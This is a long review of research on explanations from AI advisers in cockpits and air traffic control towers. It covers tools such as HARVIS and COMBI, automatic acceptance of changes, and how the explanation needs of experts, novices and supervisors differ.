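Even a two-word message takes some attention. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier assistant called FETA, which compared a pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced pilots and gave spoken prompts such as "check speed". When five professional pilots tested it in simulated landings, the prompts slightly increased workload and speed errors in the easier landings but tended to improve heading accuracy and situation awareness in the harder ones.

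This complicates the rule that busy people should get less information. The prompts were most useful when pilots had too much to monitor, perhaps because they were then more likely to have missed something. When pilots were already monitoring well, a prompt only interrupted them, and it could also overlap with messages from air traffic control. Schwerd and Schulte later reduced unnecessary alerts by checking whether the neglected flight parameter mattered at that moment.

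HARVIS, another cockpit assistant in the review, helped pilots decide whether to abandon a landing. It compared the aircraft's speed, descent path and configuration with the values for a stable approach and suggested a go-around when they differed too much. Seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without it. Their decisions were more accurate and better timed with HARVIS, but their overall workload didn't fall significantly. They reported high trust in it, particularly when it explained its reasoning.

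The experiment compared decisions made with and without the assistant, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed to the better decisions. But the task suits short explanations. Pilots know the criteria for a stable approach, so a phrase like "speed 15 knots high" gives them a reason they can check on their instruments. A phrase that short would explain much less in an unfamiliar failure.

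An adviser can also adjust its explanations as the operator's workload changes. Neerincx and colleagues recommend "dosed" information for this reason. In a virtual-reality cockpit, AdaptiveCoPilot estimated workload from brain activity, measured with infrared light, and changed how much guidance it gave and whether it used pictures, sound or text. Causse and colleagues report that eight licensed pilots tested it against ordinary guidance and guidance that changed at random. With the adaptive version, they spent more time in a suitable mental state and finished sooner.

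The comparison with random changes suggests that matching the guidance to workload helped, and not just varying it. But the pilots were doing preflight procedures, which are familiar and happen on the ground. In flight, an adaptive display might remove a line of explanation just as the pilot looks for it.

### When the AI takes over more of the work

CODA, an EU project for air traffic control, changes how work is divided between the controller and the system, as well as what the display shows. The system combines the controller's brain, skin and pulse measurements with traffic data, then selects no automation, partial delegation or full delegation. It can manage non-critical aircraft while the controller handles the rest. The screen shows which flights the controller handles, which the system handles, and the rules used to divide them.

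A controller may therefore hand the most flights to the system when she has the least attention to supervise it. The most useful explanation then may simply be who is responsible for which aircraft, which she can see at a glance. When traffic eases and the flights come back to her, she will also need to know what the system has done with them.

UPM, the Technical University of Madrid, reports results from a workshop, a small real-time simulation and a further exercise with controllers. They include improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and positive comments from controllers on situation awareness and task allocation. These results come from the project's own summary, and the system had reached only the second of nine technology readiness levels. The evaluation covered the whole package, so it doesn't show whether displaying the rules helped.

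### Diversions, where crews have minutes

HAIKU's diversion assistant, COMBI, helps crews when bad weather or a closure rules out both the destination and the backup airport. An unaided search for another airport can take 12 to 15 minutes, and crews have to consider fuel, runway length, whether the airline has maintenance or ground-handling arrangements there, and how passengers will complete their journey. COMBI identifies up to three airports in less than a minute. The crew can accept the first suggestion, look into why COMBI chose those airports, or find their own solution.

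COMBI therefore saves at least 11 minutes of searching. If a crew spent two minutes checking each airport, they would still decide in about seven minutes, roughly half the usual time. It matters whether crews use the saved time for checking, but Kirwan describes the choices open to them, not how often they looked at the reasons or whether doing so led anyone to reject a poor suggestion. According to CORDIS's report on HAIKU up to February 2024, the project had validated its explanations only for the tower assistant.

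Even with several minutes available, crews may not be able to use everything a designer could display. A second version of HARVIS suggested new routes and airports to a pilot flying alone. Eight professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator, and *HARVIS* reports that they liked the concept but that the interface needed more work before it would reduce workload. According to Causse and colleagues, pilots said it sometimes displayed too much data, which added to their workload.

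The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an adviser for emergencies, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS). In *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit*, Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies (2024) asked airline pilots what cues they would need to understand its recommendations and derived four requirements for the next version. The system was still in development two years later, when Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) compared three kinds of model that might choose the landing airport in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*.

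The data came from an online survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 scenarios. They considered seven factors, including fuel remaining, crosswind and the margin between runway length and braking distance. The researchers then recombined the airports into 7,140 scenarios and estimated which airport pilots would prefer in each.

| Model | Agreement with the estimated preference | How readable it is |
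|---|---|---|
| Rules with a separate range for each factor | 78.3% | Each rule translates into "if these values lie in these ranges, choose this airport" |
| Neural network | 82.2% | No readable rules |
| Rules with curved boundaries that combine factors | 86.3% | Rules exist, but their geometry is hard to interpret |

Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the curved rules offer the best balance between accuracy and transparency. That seems generous if the user is a pilot, since the paper also describes such rules as difficult to interpret. Even the simplest rules would be hard to use in an emergency. Each can set a lower and an upper limit on 21 values (seven factors for each of three airports), or up to 42 limits in all. An engineer could read such a rule at a desk, but a crew would need a much shorter version, such as "longest landing margin, with enough fuel".

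The accuracy percentages measure how well a model reproduces preferences estimated from 12 surveyed scenarios, not how often it would choose a safe airport. There are exactly 7,140 ways to choose three airports from the original 36, so the test scenarios reuse airports that also appeared in training. No pilots used the explanations.

### Explaining options before the emergency

Designers can provide some of the explanation during quieter parts of the flight. For a master's thesis on IPAS, Ternus (2024) designed a function for normal operations that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, gives updates and identifies suitable alternates nearby. As with a continuous display, the crew can read much of the information early, so an emergency recommendation needs to explain only what has changed. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) similarly proposes supporting pilots as they work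 towards a decision, instead of giving them a finished answer and leaving them to work backwards to check it.

Priorities can change with the emergency, however. Niermann describes another DLR assistant, which continuously evaluates the situation and recommends three airports. It has different modes for different kinds of event. A sick passenger may make a nearby hospital more important, while a technical fault may make runway length the priority. If the preferred airport changes because the priorities have changed, the assistant could explain much of the change in one or two words by showing the name of the current mode.

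HAIKU's designers were also exploring how the crew could communicate with the assistant. Dos Reis (2024) describes work in progress on a vocabulary of "operational intentions" that the crew and the assistant could share. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* develops the same idea for rerouting. If a crew could tell the assistant what they wanted to achieve, the assistant could leave out reasons that no longer mattered to them.

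### Advice that matches the operator's own strategy

People may need less explanation when the advice matches what they would have done anyway. Researchers call this match conformance, and MAHALO, an EU research project on air traffic control, compared it with transparency. For example, one controller might usually separate two aircraft by turning the one behind, and another by turning the one in front. An adviser that learned these habits could offer each controller a solution she would recognise at once. A transparent adviser might instead offer both controllers the same solution and explain it.

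Conformance is attractive when time is short, because a controller can recognise a familiar plan faster than she can follow an argument for an unfamiliar one. But her agreement with the advice isn't an independent check on it. If she habitually leaves too little room behind heavy aircraft, an adviser that has learned her habits will recommend the same spacing, and she will probably find the advice convincing.

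The Cognitive Shadow, a prototype for pilots flying alone, uses conformance more cautiously. It learns how a pilot decides and notifies the pilot only when their choice differs from its prediction. Three experienced pilots tried it on unstable approaches, using 15 variables to decide whether to continue or go around. Causse and colleagues report that models of individual pilots predicted their choices about 89% of the time, and a group model 100%.

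Such a system could catch a tired pilot departing from his usual good judgment, but not a bad habit that he follows consistently. At 89% accuracy, it would also disagree with about one decision in nine, sometimes only because its prediction was wrong. When they disagree, the pilot needs to know which variable made the difference, and on an unstable approach he has only seconds to take that in. Conformance therefore reduces the need for explanation mostly when the pilot and the system agree.

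### When silence counts as acceptance

The Alicante sequence assistant's change takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short period. Kirwan lists ten levels of automation devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

The explanation could be identical at both levels, but at level 6 the controller has to read it before the time runs out. Her silence may mean that she agrees, or that she hasn't noticed the change, is still reading, or is talking to a pilot.

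Suppose the assistant proposes 100 changes, ten of them bad, and the controller has time to read 45 of the good ones and five of the bad ones. She accepts all the good changes she reads and rejects four of the five bad ones. If changes she doesn't answer take effect automatically, all 90 good changes go through, along with six bad ones, five of which she never read. If the old order stays unless she accepts a change, only one bad change goes through, but 45 good ones are lost.

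Applying a sequence change automatically is not always safer than keeping the old order until the controller responds, or the reverse. When an arriving aircraft speeds up, the old order may no longer leave room for a departure, so keeping it could be worse. At a conventional airport, the controller also has to clear each aircraft to land or take off, which gives her another chance to notice a bad sequence. A designer could let routine changes take effect automatically but require the controller to respond when the data are old or the change affects an aircraft about to use the runway.

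Automatic acceptance also makes acceptance rates misleading. In the example, 96 of the 100 changes take effect, but the controller has approved only 46. A log should record approved changes separately from those that took effect because time ran out. A small mark on the strip could also show the controller which changes she hasn't confirmed, so she can review them in the next quiet minute.

This record could matter to the operator personally. Kirwan warns that after an accident, a court might ask why she followed faulty AI advice or ignored good advice. With automatic acceptance, she might have to justify a decision she never consciously made.

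FOCUS also acts without approval, since it is designed to switch on when it detects startle. But it changes only lights, vibrations and markings on the display. The pilot can cancel it, and ignoring it doesn't change what the aircraft does. It is therefore safer for FOCUS to give no explanation in the moment than for a system that changes the traffic plan.

### What the trials support in each condition

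| Condition | What operators can probably use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Updates on options and risks, with full reasons on request; few interruptions | Ternus's design work; FETA's prompts slightly raised workload in easy landings (five pilots) |
| High workload, familiar task | One reason that the operator can check on an instrument or display | Better go-around decisions with HARVIS (seven pilots), though the trial did not isolate the explanation |
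| Emergency with minutes to decide | A short comparison of a few options, with details on request | Pilots liked HARVIS's rerouting but sometimes found the data excessive (eight pilots); no usage figures for COMBI |
| First seconds after a startle | A pointer to the instrument that matters, with explanation in training and afterwards | Pilots ignored FOCUS's explanation screen but found its boxes useful (five pilots) |
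| AI acts unless stopped | A clear notice before the change and a record of unconfirmed changes | A design argument, not a trial result |

The advice in the startle row has the most direct support, because pilots who had both an explanation screen and simple cues used only the cues. Operators spend most of their time on routine work, but the advice for it is the least tested.

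## Whether experts, novices and supervisors need different explanations

A trainee, an experienced controller and a supervisor could want different things from an explanation of the same swap. One response is to write a version for each of them. EASA leans this way, since it expects novices to need more detail than experienced users. The alternative is to give everyone the same explanation, partly because people who work together have to be able to talk about it.

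### The case for tailoring

An explanation has to connect the advice to something the reader already knows. "Third aircraft would miss its slot" is a complete reason for a controller who knows how long an aircraft can wait for a new slot. A trainee who doesn't know this needs another sentence to explain it. If everyone were shown that sentence, the experienced controller would have to read past it 20 times in a busy hour.

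In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, a review for the German Aerospace Center, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) looked at 236 articles and examined 48 of them in depth. They concluded that designers must consider the user's situation, knowledge of the work and mental capacity at the time. But the two main user groups they found were developers and end users, so the review supports tailoring explanations in general more than it supports any particular division among controllers.

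Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe a working IBM demonstration about loan applications, with separate screens for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist. These three people have different decisions to make, but two controllers at the same desk face the same one. The case for giving the controllers different explanations therefore has to rest on what each of them knows.

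### Experts in the work who are new to the AI

A controller's knowledge of traffic is separate from her knowledge of the adviser, and a designer who asks only whether she is an expert will confuse the two.

| | New to the adviser | Used to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Experienced in the work** | Can recognise a bad sequence but doesn't know when the adviser tends to produce one. Needs its limits, its data sources and its past errors | Knows both. Needs mainly the exceptions, such as old data or an unusual reason |
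| **New to the work** | Knows neither. Needs to learn why departure order matters as well as where the adviser fails | Can predict the adviser but might not manage without it. Needs reasons in terms of the traffic, and practice alone |

A controller with twenty years in the tower belongs in the top left cell during her first week with the adviser. She may be worse off than a beginner in one respect, because she brings assumptions from the old equipment. If her previous display refreshed slot times every few seconds, she may assume the adviser does too. A usability testing specialist interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues had seen novices outperform experts when a new system replaced an old one. The experts were slower because things weren't where they expected them.

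Kirwan recalls in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with computer screens, at first led to a spate of accidents in which automation played a part. The crews already knew how to fly, but the automation was new.

The opposite combination is becoming more common. Simkute found signs in the literature of a gap between newer professionals, who understand AI but know less about the work, and older ones, who know the work but understand less about AI. A single switch between "novice" and "expert" would serve both groups badly. A system that set it by years of service would hide the adviser's limits from veterans who have not yet learned them.

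### What people opened in early rule-based advisers

Researchers were comparing experts and novices long before machine learning became common, using knowledge-based systems, which draw on rules and reasoning taken from human specialists. In Mao's *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students used one of these systems to analyse a company's finances. They could ask how the system had reached a conclusion, why the conclusion mattered, or how it fitted with the other conclusions and the overall goal.

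"How" questions made up a much larger share of the professionals' requests, while the students asked more of the other two questions. Professionals may already know why a company's cash position matters and want to check how the system assessed it. But when the interface linked the advice directly to background explanations, both groups opened more of them and made more accurate decisions. Making explanations easy to reach may matter as much as deciding whom they are for.

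In think-aloud recordings from the same line of research, people asked for explanations when something in the output looked odd to them. What looks odd depends on what the person knows, so a novice may overlook a line that an expert would question.

A later experiment used a working system and 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 less senior. The junior staff made more use of definitions and of general explanations available before the recommendation appeared. The senior staff preferred explanations of the recommendation itself and of procedure. Among the senior staff, those who read more of these explanations also followed the system's recommendations more closely, which is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

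A simulated adviser influenced experts less than novices in a study of group decisions. *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) compared six groups of professional loan officers with nine groups of business students. Each group of three rated a company on six questions, using an adviser that contained the reasoning of six senior analysts. At the start, the professionals and students were about equally far from the analysts' ratings. After using the system, the students' groups were 4.9 points away in total and the professionals' groups were 6.8 points away. The professionals also disagreed more with one another and rated the system as less useful.

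Nah and Benbasat connect this with earlier work by Mao and Benbasat (2000), who suggested that experts are less likely to take such advice into account because their own problem-solving has become automatic. They also think experts defend their first opinions. Both may be true, but the measure can't separate stubbornness from good judgment, because it counts any move towards the views of the analysts behind the system as an improvement. One professional rejected the system's conclusion that the company was accepting slower sales relative to its assets in return for higher profit margins. The professional argued that the higher margins might have another cause and that the slow sales might just be the result of bad management. A tower supervisor would want to hear that kind of objection.

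### Studies of machine-learning advice

The more recent studies find smaller differences between experts and novices than one might expect. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) showed 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Some of the physicians were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66%. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.41%, which could have been chance.

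Both groups did better with the marks, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two gains was larger than chance, so the experiment does not show that only non-specialists need them. The marks also seemed to help the radiologists considerably on the hardest X-ray. A specialist with a difficult image may need the marks about as much as a non-specialist with an ordinary one, so how hard the case is for the reader could be a better guide than job title to who needs them. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the results do not show whether the marks help readers catch wrong advice.

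Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, did include wrong advice. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, that is, for effort instead of ability. All participants first studied the same guidance. An AI system based on GPT-4 then gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong.

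| What participants saw | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| The AI's answer | 66% | 76% |
| The answer with written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| The answer with highlighted text | 65% | 79% |
| The answer with both | 72% | 84% |

Tutors were generally better at resisting wrong advice, but written reasoning increased overreliance across participants and cut the tutors' advantage from about ten percentage points to about five. The exact gaps are uncertain because each participant saw only four wrong answers per condition. Still, the results give designers no reason to assume that persuasive text is safe for experienced people.

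The tutors overrode good advice as well as bad, so they ended up slightly less accurate overall (71% against 75%). They had been no better than the others without the AI, so Chen and colleagues compared people with and without tutoring experience more than people who were good and bad at this task. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both added four or five seconds to a judgment that had taken six or seven.

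In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation of the factors behind it. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose by nearly equal amounts in the two groups, from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. The doctors received the prediction and the explanation together, so it isn't clear how much the explanation contributed to either gain.

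Experts and novices may differ more in how they work with AI than in what they need to read. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often copied the output, delegated the task or checked the output only superficially. If trainee controllers behave the same way, they will be the group least likely to open a novice version that gives the most detail.

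### The expertise reversal effect

Research on teaching offers a reason to give experts less explanation. In experiments reported by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller in 1998, apprentices who were new to wiring diagrams learned better when the diagrams included explanatory text, but after more training they did better with the diagram alone. In 2003, Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues named this pattern the expertise reversal effect.

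The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new items at once. A beginner sees each switch and wire as a separate item, and the text groups them for her. An expert already sees the circuit as one familiar pattern. She tends to read the text anyway if it is there, and matching it against what she knows takes up attention without adding anything.

A true reversal means that the same guidance helps beginners and harms experts. Suppose a full explanation raises the number of faulty swaps that beginners catch from four in ten to six in ten. The effect has reversed if the same explanation lowers the number that experts catch from eight in ten to seven in ten, but not if experts still catch eight in ten and so gain nothing.

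By that standard, the evidence from AI advice is thin. Gaube and colleagues found a smaller gain among specialists but no harm. Chen and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change accuracy. The loan officers found their system less useful than the students did, but Nah and Benbasat did not test whether the officers would have done better without its explanations. A direct test would vary the amount of explanation and follow the same operators as they gained experience. Until someone runs one, the reversal is only a reasonable hypothesis about AI advisers.

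The effect also applies to only part of what an adviser might explain. A veteran doesn't need to read why slots matter, and the sentence may distract her. But she can't know from experience that this particular slot time is ten minutes old. A designer who cuts explanations for experts because of the effect could safely remove the tutorial but should keep the data.

### What people in different roles asked for

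According to Hoffman and colleagues, many papers match types of explanation to types of user, but mostly by speculation. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, for an average of 23 minutes each, and compiled the answers into a "playbook" of the explanations that people in each role want. Four of these roles are similar to those of the people around a tower adviser.

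| Role | What they want to understand | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| End user | How the system works in general, why it gave a particular result, and what data went in | A chance to explore its behaviour; contact with its developers |
| Trainer | Many edge cases, meaning situations near the limits of what the system can handle | Enough understanding to explain the system to trainees |
| System evaluator | How inputs relate to outputs, and how the system handles trade-offs in real conditions | Developers to ask when it does something bizarre; a network of experienced users |
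| Program manager | Strengths, weaknesses and assumptions about the data | Trusted engineers and experienced practitioners |

The interviews gave less support to tailoring explanations by role than the table suggests. People in different roles often wanted the same thing explained in the same way. End users and policy analysts, for example, might both need to understand edge cases. All but two participants had experience in more than one role, so it was often unclear which row of the table they belonged in. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that tying one form of explanation to one group may be impractical.

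Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Many preferred to change an input and see what happened, or to ask someone who knew the system. They also asked about the data more often than about how the AI worked. A controller could explore the adviser in the same way on a training simulator, by moving a slot time and seeing whether the order changed.

With 18 participants, few of whom were mainly end users, the playbook is best used as a set of prompts for a design team.

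### What supervisors need

The playbook has no entry for the supervisor of an operations room. The closest entries are the system evaluator and the trainer, because a supervisor reviews how the adviser performs and prepares others to use it.

When a supervisor reviews a bad swap, she first has to establish whether the controller accepted it or it took effect automatically, what the screen showed at that moment, and which details the controller had opened. The tower assistant's session log covers part of this. An explanation that the system generates the next morning would be a poor substitute, since it might draw on corrected data or an updated model. The supervisor also knows the outcome, which makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. A replay that shows only what was visible before the decision would help her judge it fairly.

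A supervisor can also see patterns that no controller can. Suppose 12 controllers each receive 100 recommendations a week, including three within five minutes of a slot change. If one of those three is wrong, each controller sees one such error a week and may put it down to bad luck, but the supervisor can see 12 errors in 36 cases. If the adviser is wrong only 3% of the time otherwise, its overall error rate is still about 4%, so she will find the problem only if she sorts the records by situation. To do that she needs counts and categories across shifts, which a detailed account of one swap won't provide.

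The same records can supply the edge cases that trainers want. A supervisor could build a simulator exercise from last month's errors after slot changes, so that trainees learn to recognise the situation before it comes up in live traffic. She must also be able to explain the adviser to others. One interviewee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues disliked having to give a commander an answer without knowing how the system had produced it. A tower supervisor could be in the same position with an airline or an investigator.

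Detailed records can make controllers' checking look more careful than it is. Controllers who know that a supervisor will see whether they opened an explanation may start to open explanations for the record, without reading them.

### The case against tailoring

People in a control room depend on one another to keep track of what is happening. Theis and colleagues consider team communication essential in critical situations and want AI systems to support it. Giving each role a different explanation could make that communication harder. Suppose the controller is told that the reason for a swap is a fast arriving aircraft, while the supervisor is told that it is a departure about to lose its slot. Both may be true, but when they discuss the swap, each has half of the reason and may think the other has misread the screen. At a handover, a controller whose screen hides the age of the slot data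 could take over from a colleague who had been relying on that information.

Tailoring also requires the system to infer what kind of user it has. If a controller rarely opens explanations, the system might infer that she needs fewer of them, but she could be either an expert who can see the reasons for herself or a novice who accepts everything. The inference can also become outdated within a shift, for instance when a veteran meets a kind of disruption she has never handled.

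Supporters of tailoring can answer that layered explanations already let users choose for themselves, so nobody has to guess which explanation they need. This is a good answer as long as the top layer, including any warning about old data, uses the same words on every screen. Supervisors can have their statistics in a separate view.

The studies of experts and novices generally offered both groups the same explanations, so they can't show whether tailoring explanations to the reader would lead to better decisions than giving everyone the same version. They do show that people with different backgrounds open different explanations and react somewhat differently. None of them measured what happens when two colleagues with different versions have to agree.

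### Operators who have never worked without the AI

An experienced controller today can compare the adviser's recommended order with the one she would have chosen, but a controller who trains with the adviser from her first day may never learn to work out an order herself.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they later perform without it. Novices stand to gain most from AI because they know least, but they may also have most to lose, since it can spare them the effort that builds expertise. The paper also raises the more hopeful possibility that people learn from the AI's output much as they would from watching a colleague.

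An explanation is a weak safeguard for a controller who learned from the adviser what a good sequence looks like, because its reasons will sound right to her even when they are wrong. She also can't ask why its order is better than hers, because she doesn't have one of her own. The MAHALO project studied the reverse case, in which the adviser learns the controller's habits.

She would have some advantages over today's veterans. After years with the adviser, she would probably know its weaknesses well, including its trouble with slot changes. She could also still check a fact against an independent source, such as the radar or a call to the crew, but she would find it hard to check the judgment about the whole sequence.

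For this reason, training may matter more to her than the wording of any explanation. Besides making trainees commit to their own sequence first, instructors could run regular sessions with the adviser switched off. Kirwan notes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that pilots already train to take over when automation, such as an automatic landing, fails. Simkute wants explanations themselves to help people develop professional skills. An explanation would then teach the controller how to weigh a slot against a late change for two taxiing crews, as well as telling her the result.

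Supervisors usually start out as operators. Once the first controllers who have always worked with the adviser become supervisors, supervisors will also lack an independent standard for judging its advice. A tower that is likely to need such a standard could start recording now how its controllers sequence traffic unaided.

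## How to find out what explanations people need

Finding out what explanations controllers need from an AI adviser takes more than one method, because what they ask for may differ from what they open during a shift, and both may differ from what helps them reject a bad swap. A controller might request the adviser's full reasoning, never open it in six months, and catch most of the adviser's errors by checking how old the slot time is, which she never thought to mention.

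Air traffic projects have often built displays first and consulted air traffic controllers (ATCOs) afterwards. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. ARTIMATION, a European project, used three methods to chart the factors behind predicted take-off delays. Controllers criticised all three because the charts didn't show why those factors mattered in operations. When the same project tested advice on keeping aircraft apart, controllers preferred the display with no explanation, as they did in a separate study by Pushparaj and colleagues. In the MAHALO project, matching the advice to the controller's own strategy had measurable effects, but making the adviser more transparent did not.

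These results could mean that controllers don't need explanations, or that the designers explained the wrong things. Studying controllers' needs before building anything helps to tell which is true.

### Starting from the work

Goal-directed task analysis, a method associated with Endsley's work on situation awareness, starts with people's goals and considers the technology later. An analyst interviews experienced operators, breaks their main goals into subgoals, and lists the decisions each subgoal involves. For each decision, the analyst asks what the operator must perceive, understand and predict. Operators then correct the combined analysis.

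In the tower, one subgoal might be to get departures away within their slots. To meet it, the controller has to decide whether the third aircraft should go before the second. She has to perceive the slot time and both aircraft's positions, understand whether the third will miss its slot, and project whether the displaced aircraft will block an arrival. The designer can then mark which of these facts the controller already has and which only the adviser could supply.

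This gives a thorough list of what the decision requires, but doesn't show what matters most when there are only five seconds to decide. It can also leave out questions about the adviser itself, such as how often it is wrong after a slot change. The analyst can include these questions by treating "whether to rely on the adviser" as a decision too.

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, starts from an incident instead. The interviewer asks the controller to recall one in which her judgment made a difference, such as when she noticed the sequence on the screen was wrong. She tells the story without interruption, and they build a timeline together. At each decision point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected, and what would have changed her mind. Finally, they consider how the incident might have gone differently, for example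 with a trainee at the desk.

An operator asked about a specific incident may remember that a pilot's hesitation on the radio made her doubt the slot time, a clue she would probably not mention in a general interview. But she can only describe errors she noticed, so she won't mention a bad swap she accepted if she never found out it was bad. When an AI adviser is new, operators have no incidents with it to describe, so the interviewer has to ask about older equipment.

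To turn interviews with analysts into a design, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) broke them into distinct statements and grouped the statements by theme to form an explanation framework. They used their findings to design Pan, a prototype that answers questions in criminal investigations.

### Question banks

A question bank gives people something to react to. Liao, Gruen and Miller published one in 2020. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the bank's six topics: the data used, the outputs, the system's performance, how it works overall, why it did or didn't produce a result, and what would happen under other conditions.

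A researcher could show a controller a recommended swap and ask which of these questions she would want answered:

- Why should the third aircraft go first?
- Why not keep the current order?
- What if the slot moved to 14:30?
- What would have to change for the second aircraft to stay ahead?
- How much could the taxi time change without altering the order?

The method is quick and prompts people to consider questions they wouldn't have thought of, but they can easily say yes to all of them. A controller who ticks all five questions may have time for only one answer, so the researcher should ask her which she would choose if she had ten seconds to make a decision, and then what a useful answer would look like.

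The bank is biased towards the types of question that existing explanation methods could address, because Liao and colleagues built it around them. They used it to interview 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, not operators. A controller might first want to know whether anyone has told the crew about the swap, and none of the six topics clearly covers that. Researchers should therefore ask controllers for their own questions before showing them the list.

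### A person playing the AI, and logs of use

Before the software exists, a person can play its part. The controller works in a simulator while a hidden colleague proposes swaps and answers her questions through the screen. Researchers record what she asks, when she asks it and how busy she is. In the trial of the startle assistant FOCUS, a researcher similarly acted as the startle detector.

The controller asks questions in her own words while she works, so the recording also shows when she asks nothing. But the hidden colleague playing the adviser may be too helpful, because a person can understand a vague question and add a useful fact that the finished adviser wouldn't have. Researchers can limit this by giving the colleague only the data the adviser would receive and a fixed set of replies.

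Once a working version exists, it can log which layers people open, for how long, in what traffic, and what they do next. Logs cover every shift with little effort, but totals can mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 swaps rest on an old slot time, and controllers open the data-source layer for 20 of the 1,000. They are using the layer well if 18 of the swaps they open it for are faulty, but they are missing nearly all the faults if only one is. The total is 20 in both cases, so the log is useful only if someone later checks which swaps were faulty.

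Even then, an opened layer may go unread, and an unopened one may contain the fact that the controller needed.

### What eight controllers said

Fennedy and colleagues wanted to know why controllers would need an explanation. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Three were instructors. Each online session lasted two to three and a half hours and used a shared whiteboard.

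The controllers first talked about their views of AI and the explanations they had received or given in training. They then imagined managing a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had detected a conflict between aircraft and proposed turning one and changing another's altitude. The researchers presented 11 possible goals, adapted from a framework for other fields, in random order. For each goal, controllers said whether they would accept the advice, whether they needed an explanation, and what it should contain. Finally, they sorted the goals, mostly by importance.

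| Goal or situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | All eight |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | Seven |
| Understanding why similar conflicts received different advice | Six |
| Learning from the AI | Six |
| Resolving a disagreement, improving the advice, or balancing several objectives | About half in each case |
| Doubting an unfamiliar system | One, with two more wanting explanations on request |
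| Already agreeing with the AI | None, with one wanting explanations on request |

The controllers most often wanted explanations for the work they considered least important. Reporting had a median importance rank of 9.25 out of 11 and communication with supervisors 9.5, compared with 1.5 for safety. With so few participants, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

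The wording of the goals may account for much of this. The card about supervisors required controllers to explain why the advice was the safest option, and the card about reports required them to document their reasons. Either task would be hard without an explanation. The counts are therefore weak evidence that explanations matter more after a shift than during it.

The detailed answers are more useful to a designer. For live work, controllers suggested a "Why?" button to show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. They wanted to be able to switch explanations off, and one said keywords would be enough. For reviews, they wanted explanations alongside radar playback. Two also thought the AI could write a report that protected them. A supervisor should resist that idea, because a text written to defend the controller can't also be a neutral record of what she saw.

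Five controllers thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted the system, partly because they would doubt its explanation too. They would apparently rather rely on their own judgment, whereas EASA assumes that people with low trust may ask for more detail.

The finding about agreement matters most for the tower. All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven wanted no explanation of it. Skipping the explanation saves time, but if a controller and her adviser are both using the same out-of-date slot time, she would feel no need for the explanation that could reveal the error. People can't tell an interviewer about a need they don't feel, and the study gave the controllers no real advice to misjudge. Fennedy and colleagues call the study preliminary and want objective measures to follow.

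### What the intelligence workshops contributed

Intelligence analysts also have to act on incomplete data and justify their conclusions to others. *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, from the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), combines literature reviews with workshops at the National Cyber Security Centre. Working in pairs or threes, workshop participants mapped their work process with sticky notes and marked the stakeholders in it. A map like this can reveal people who wouldn't come up in an interview about one screen, such as whoever prepares the data.

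CREST treats explanation as the way people reach and keep common ground, or agreement on which features of a situation matter and why. It describes three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a set of features that usually occur together, a "belief" is a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to an action. In the tower, the cluster might be a late pushback, a long taxi and a missed slot. The belief is that the long taxi uses up the remaining time, and the policy is to move an aircraft in this situation forward if the one ahead can wait.

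*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) adds that people must be able to challenge an explanation as well as receive it. They can dispute the facts or their relevance. When a controller rejects a swap in a simulator, researchers can ask which of these she disputes. If she says the slot has moved, she needs to see the adviser's data. If she says the slot is correct but the crew can easily get another, she needs to see how the adviser weighed a missed slot against a late change.

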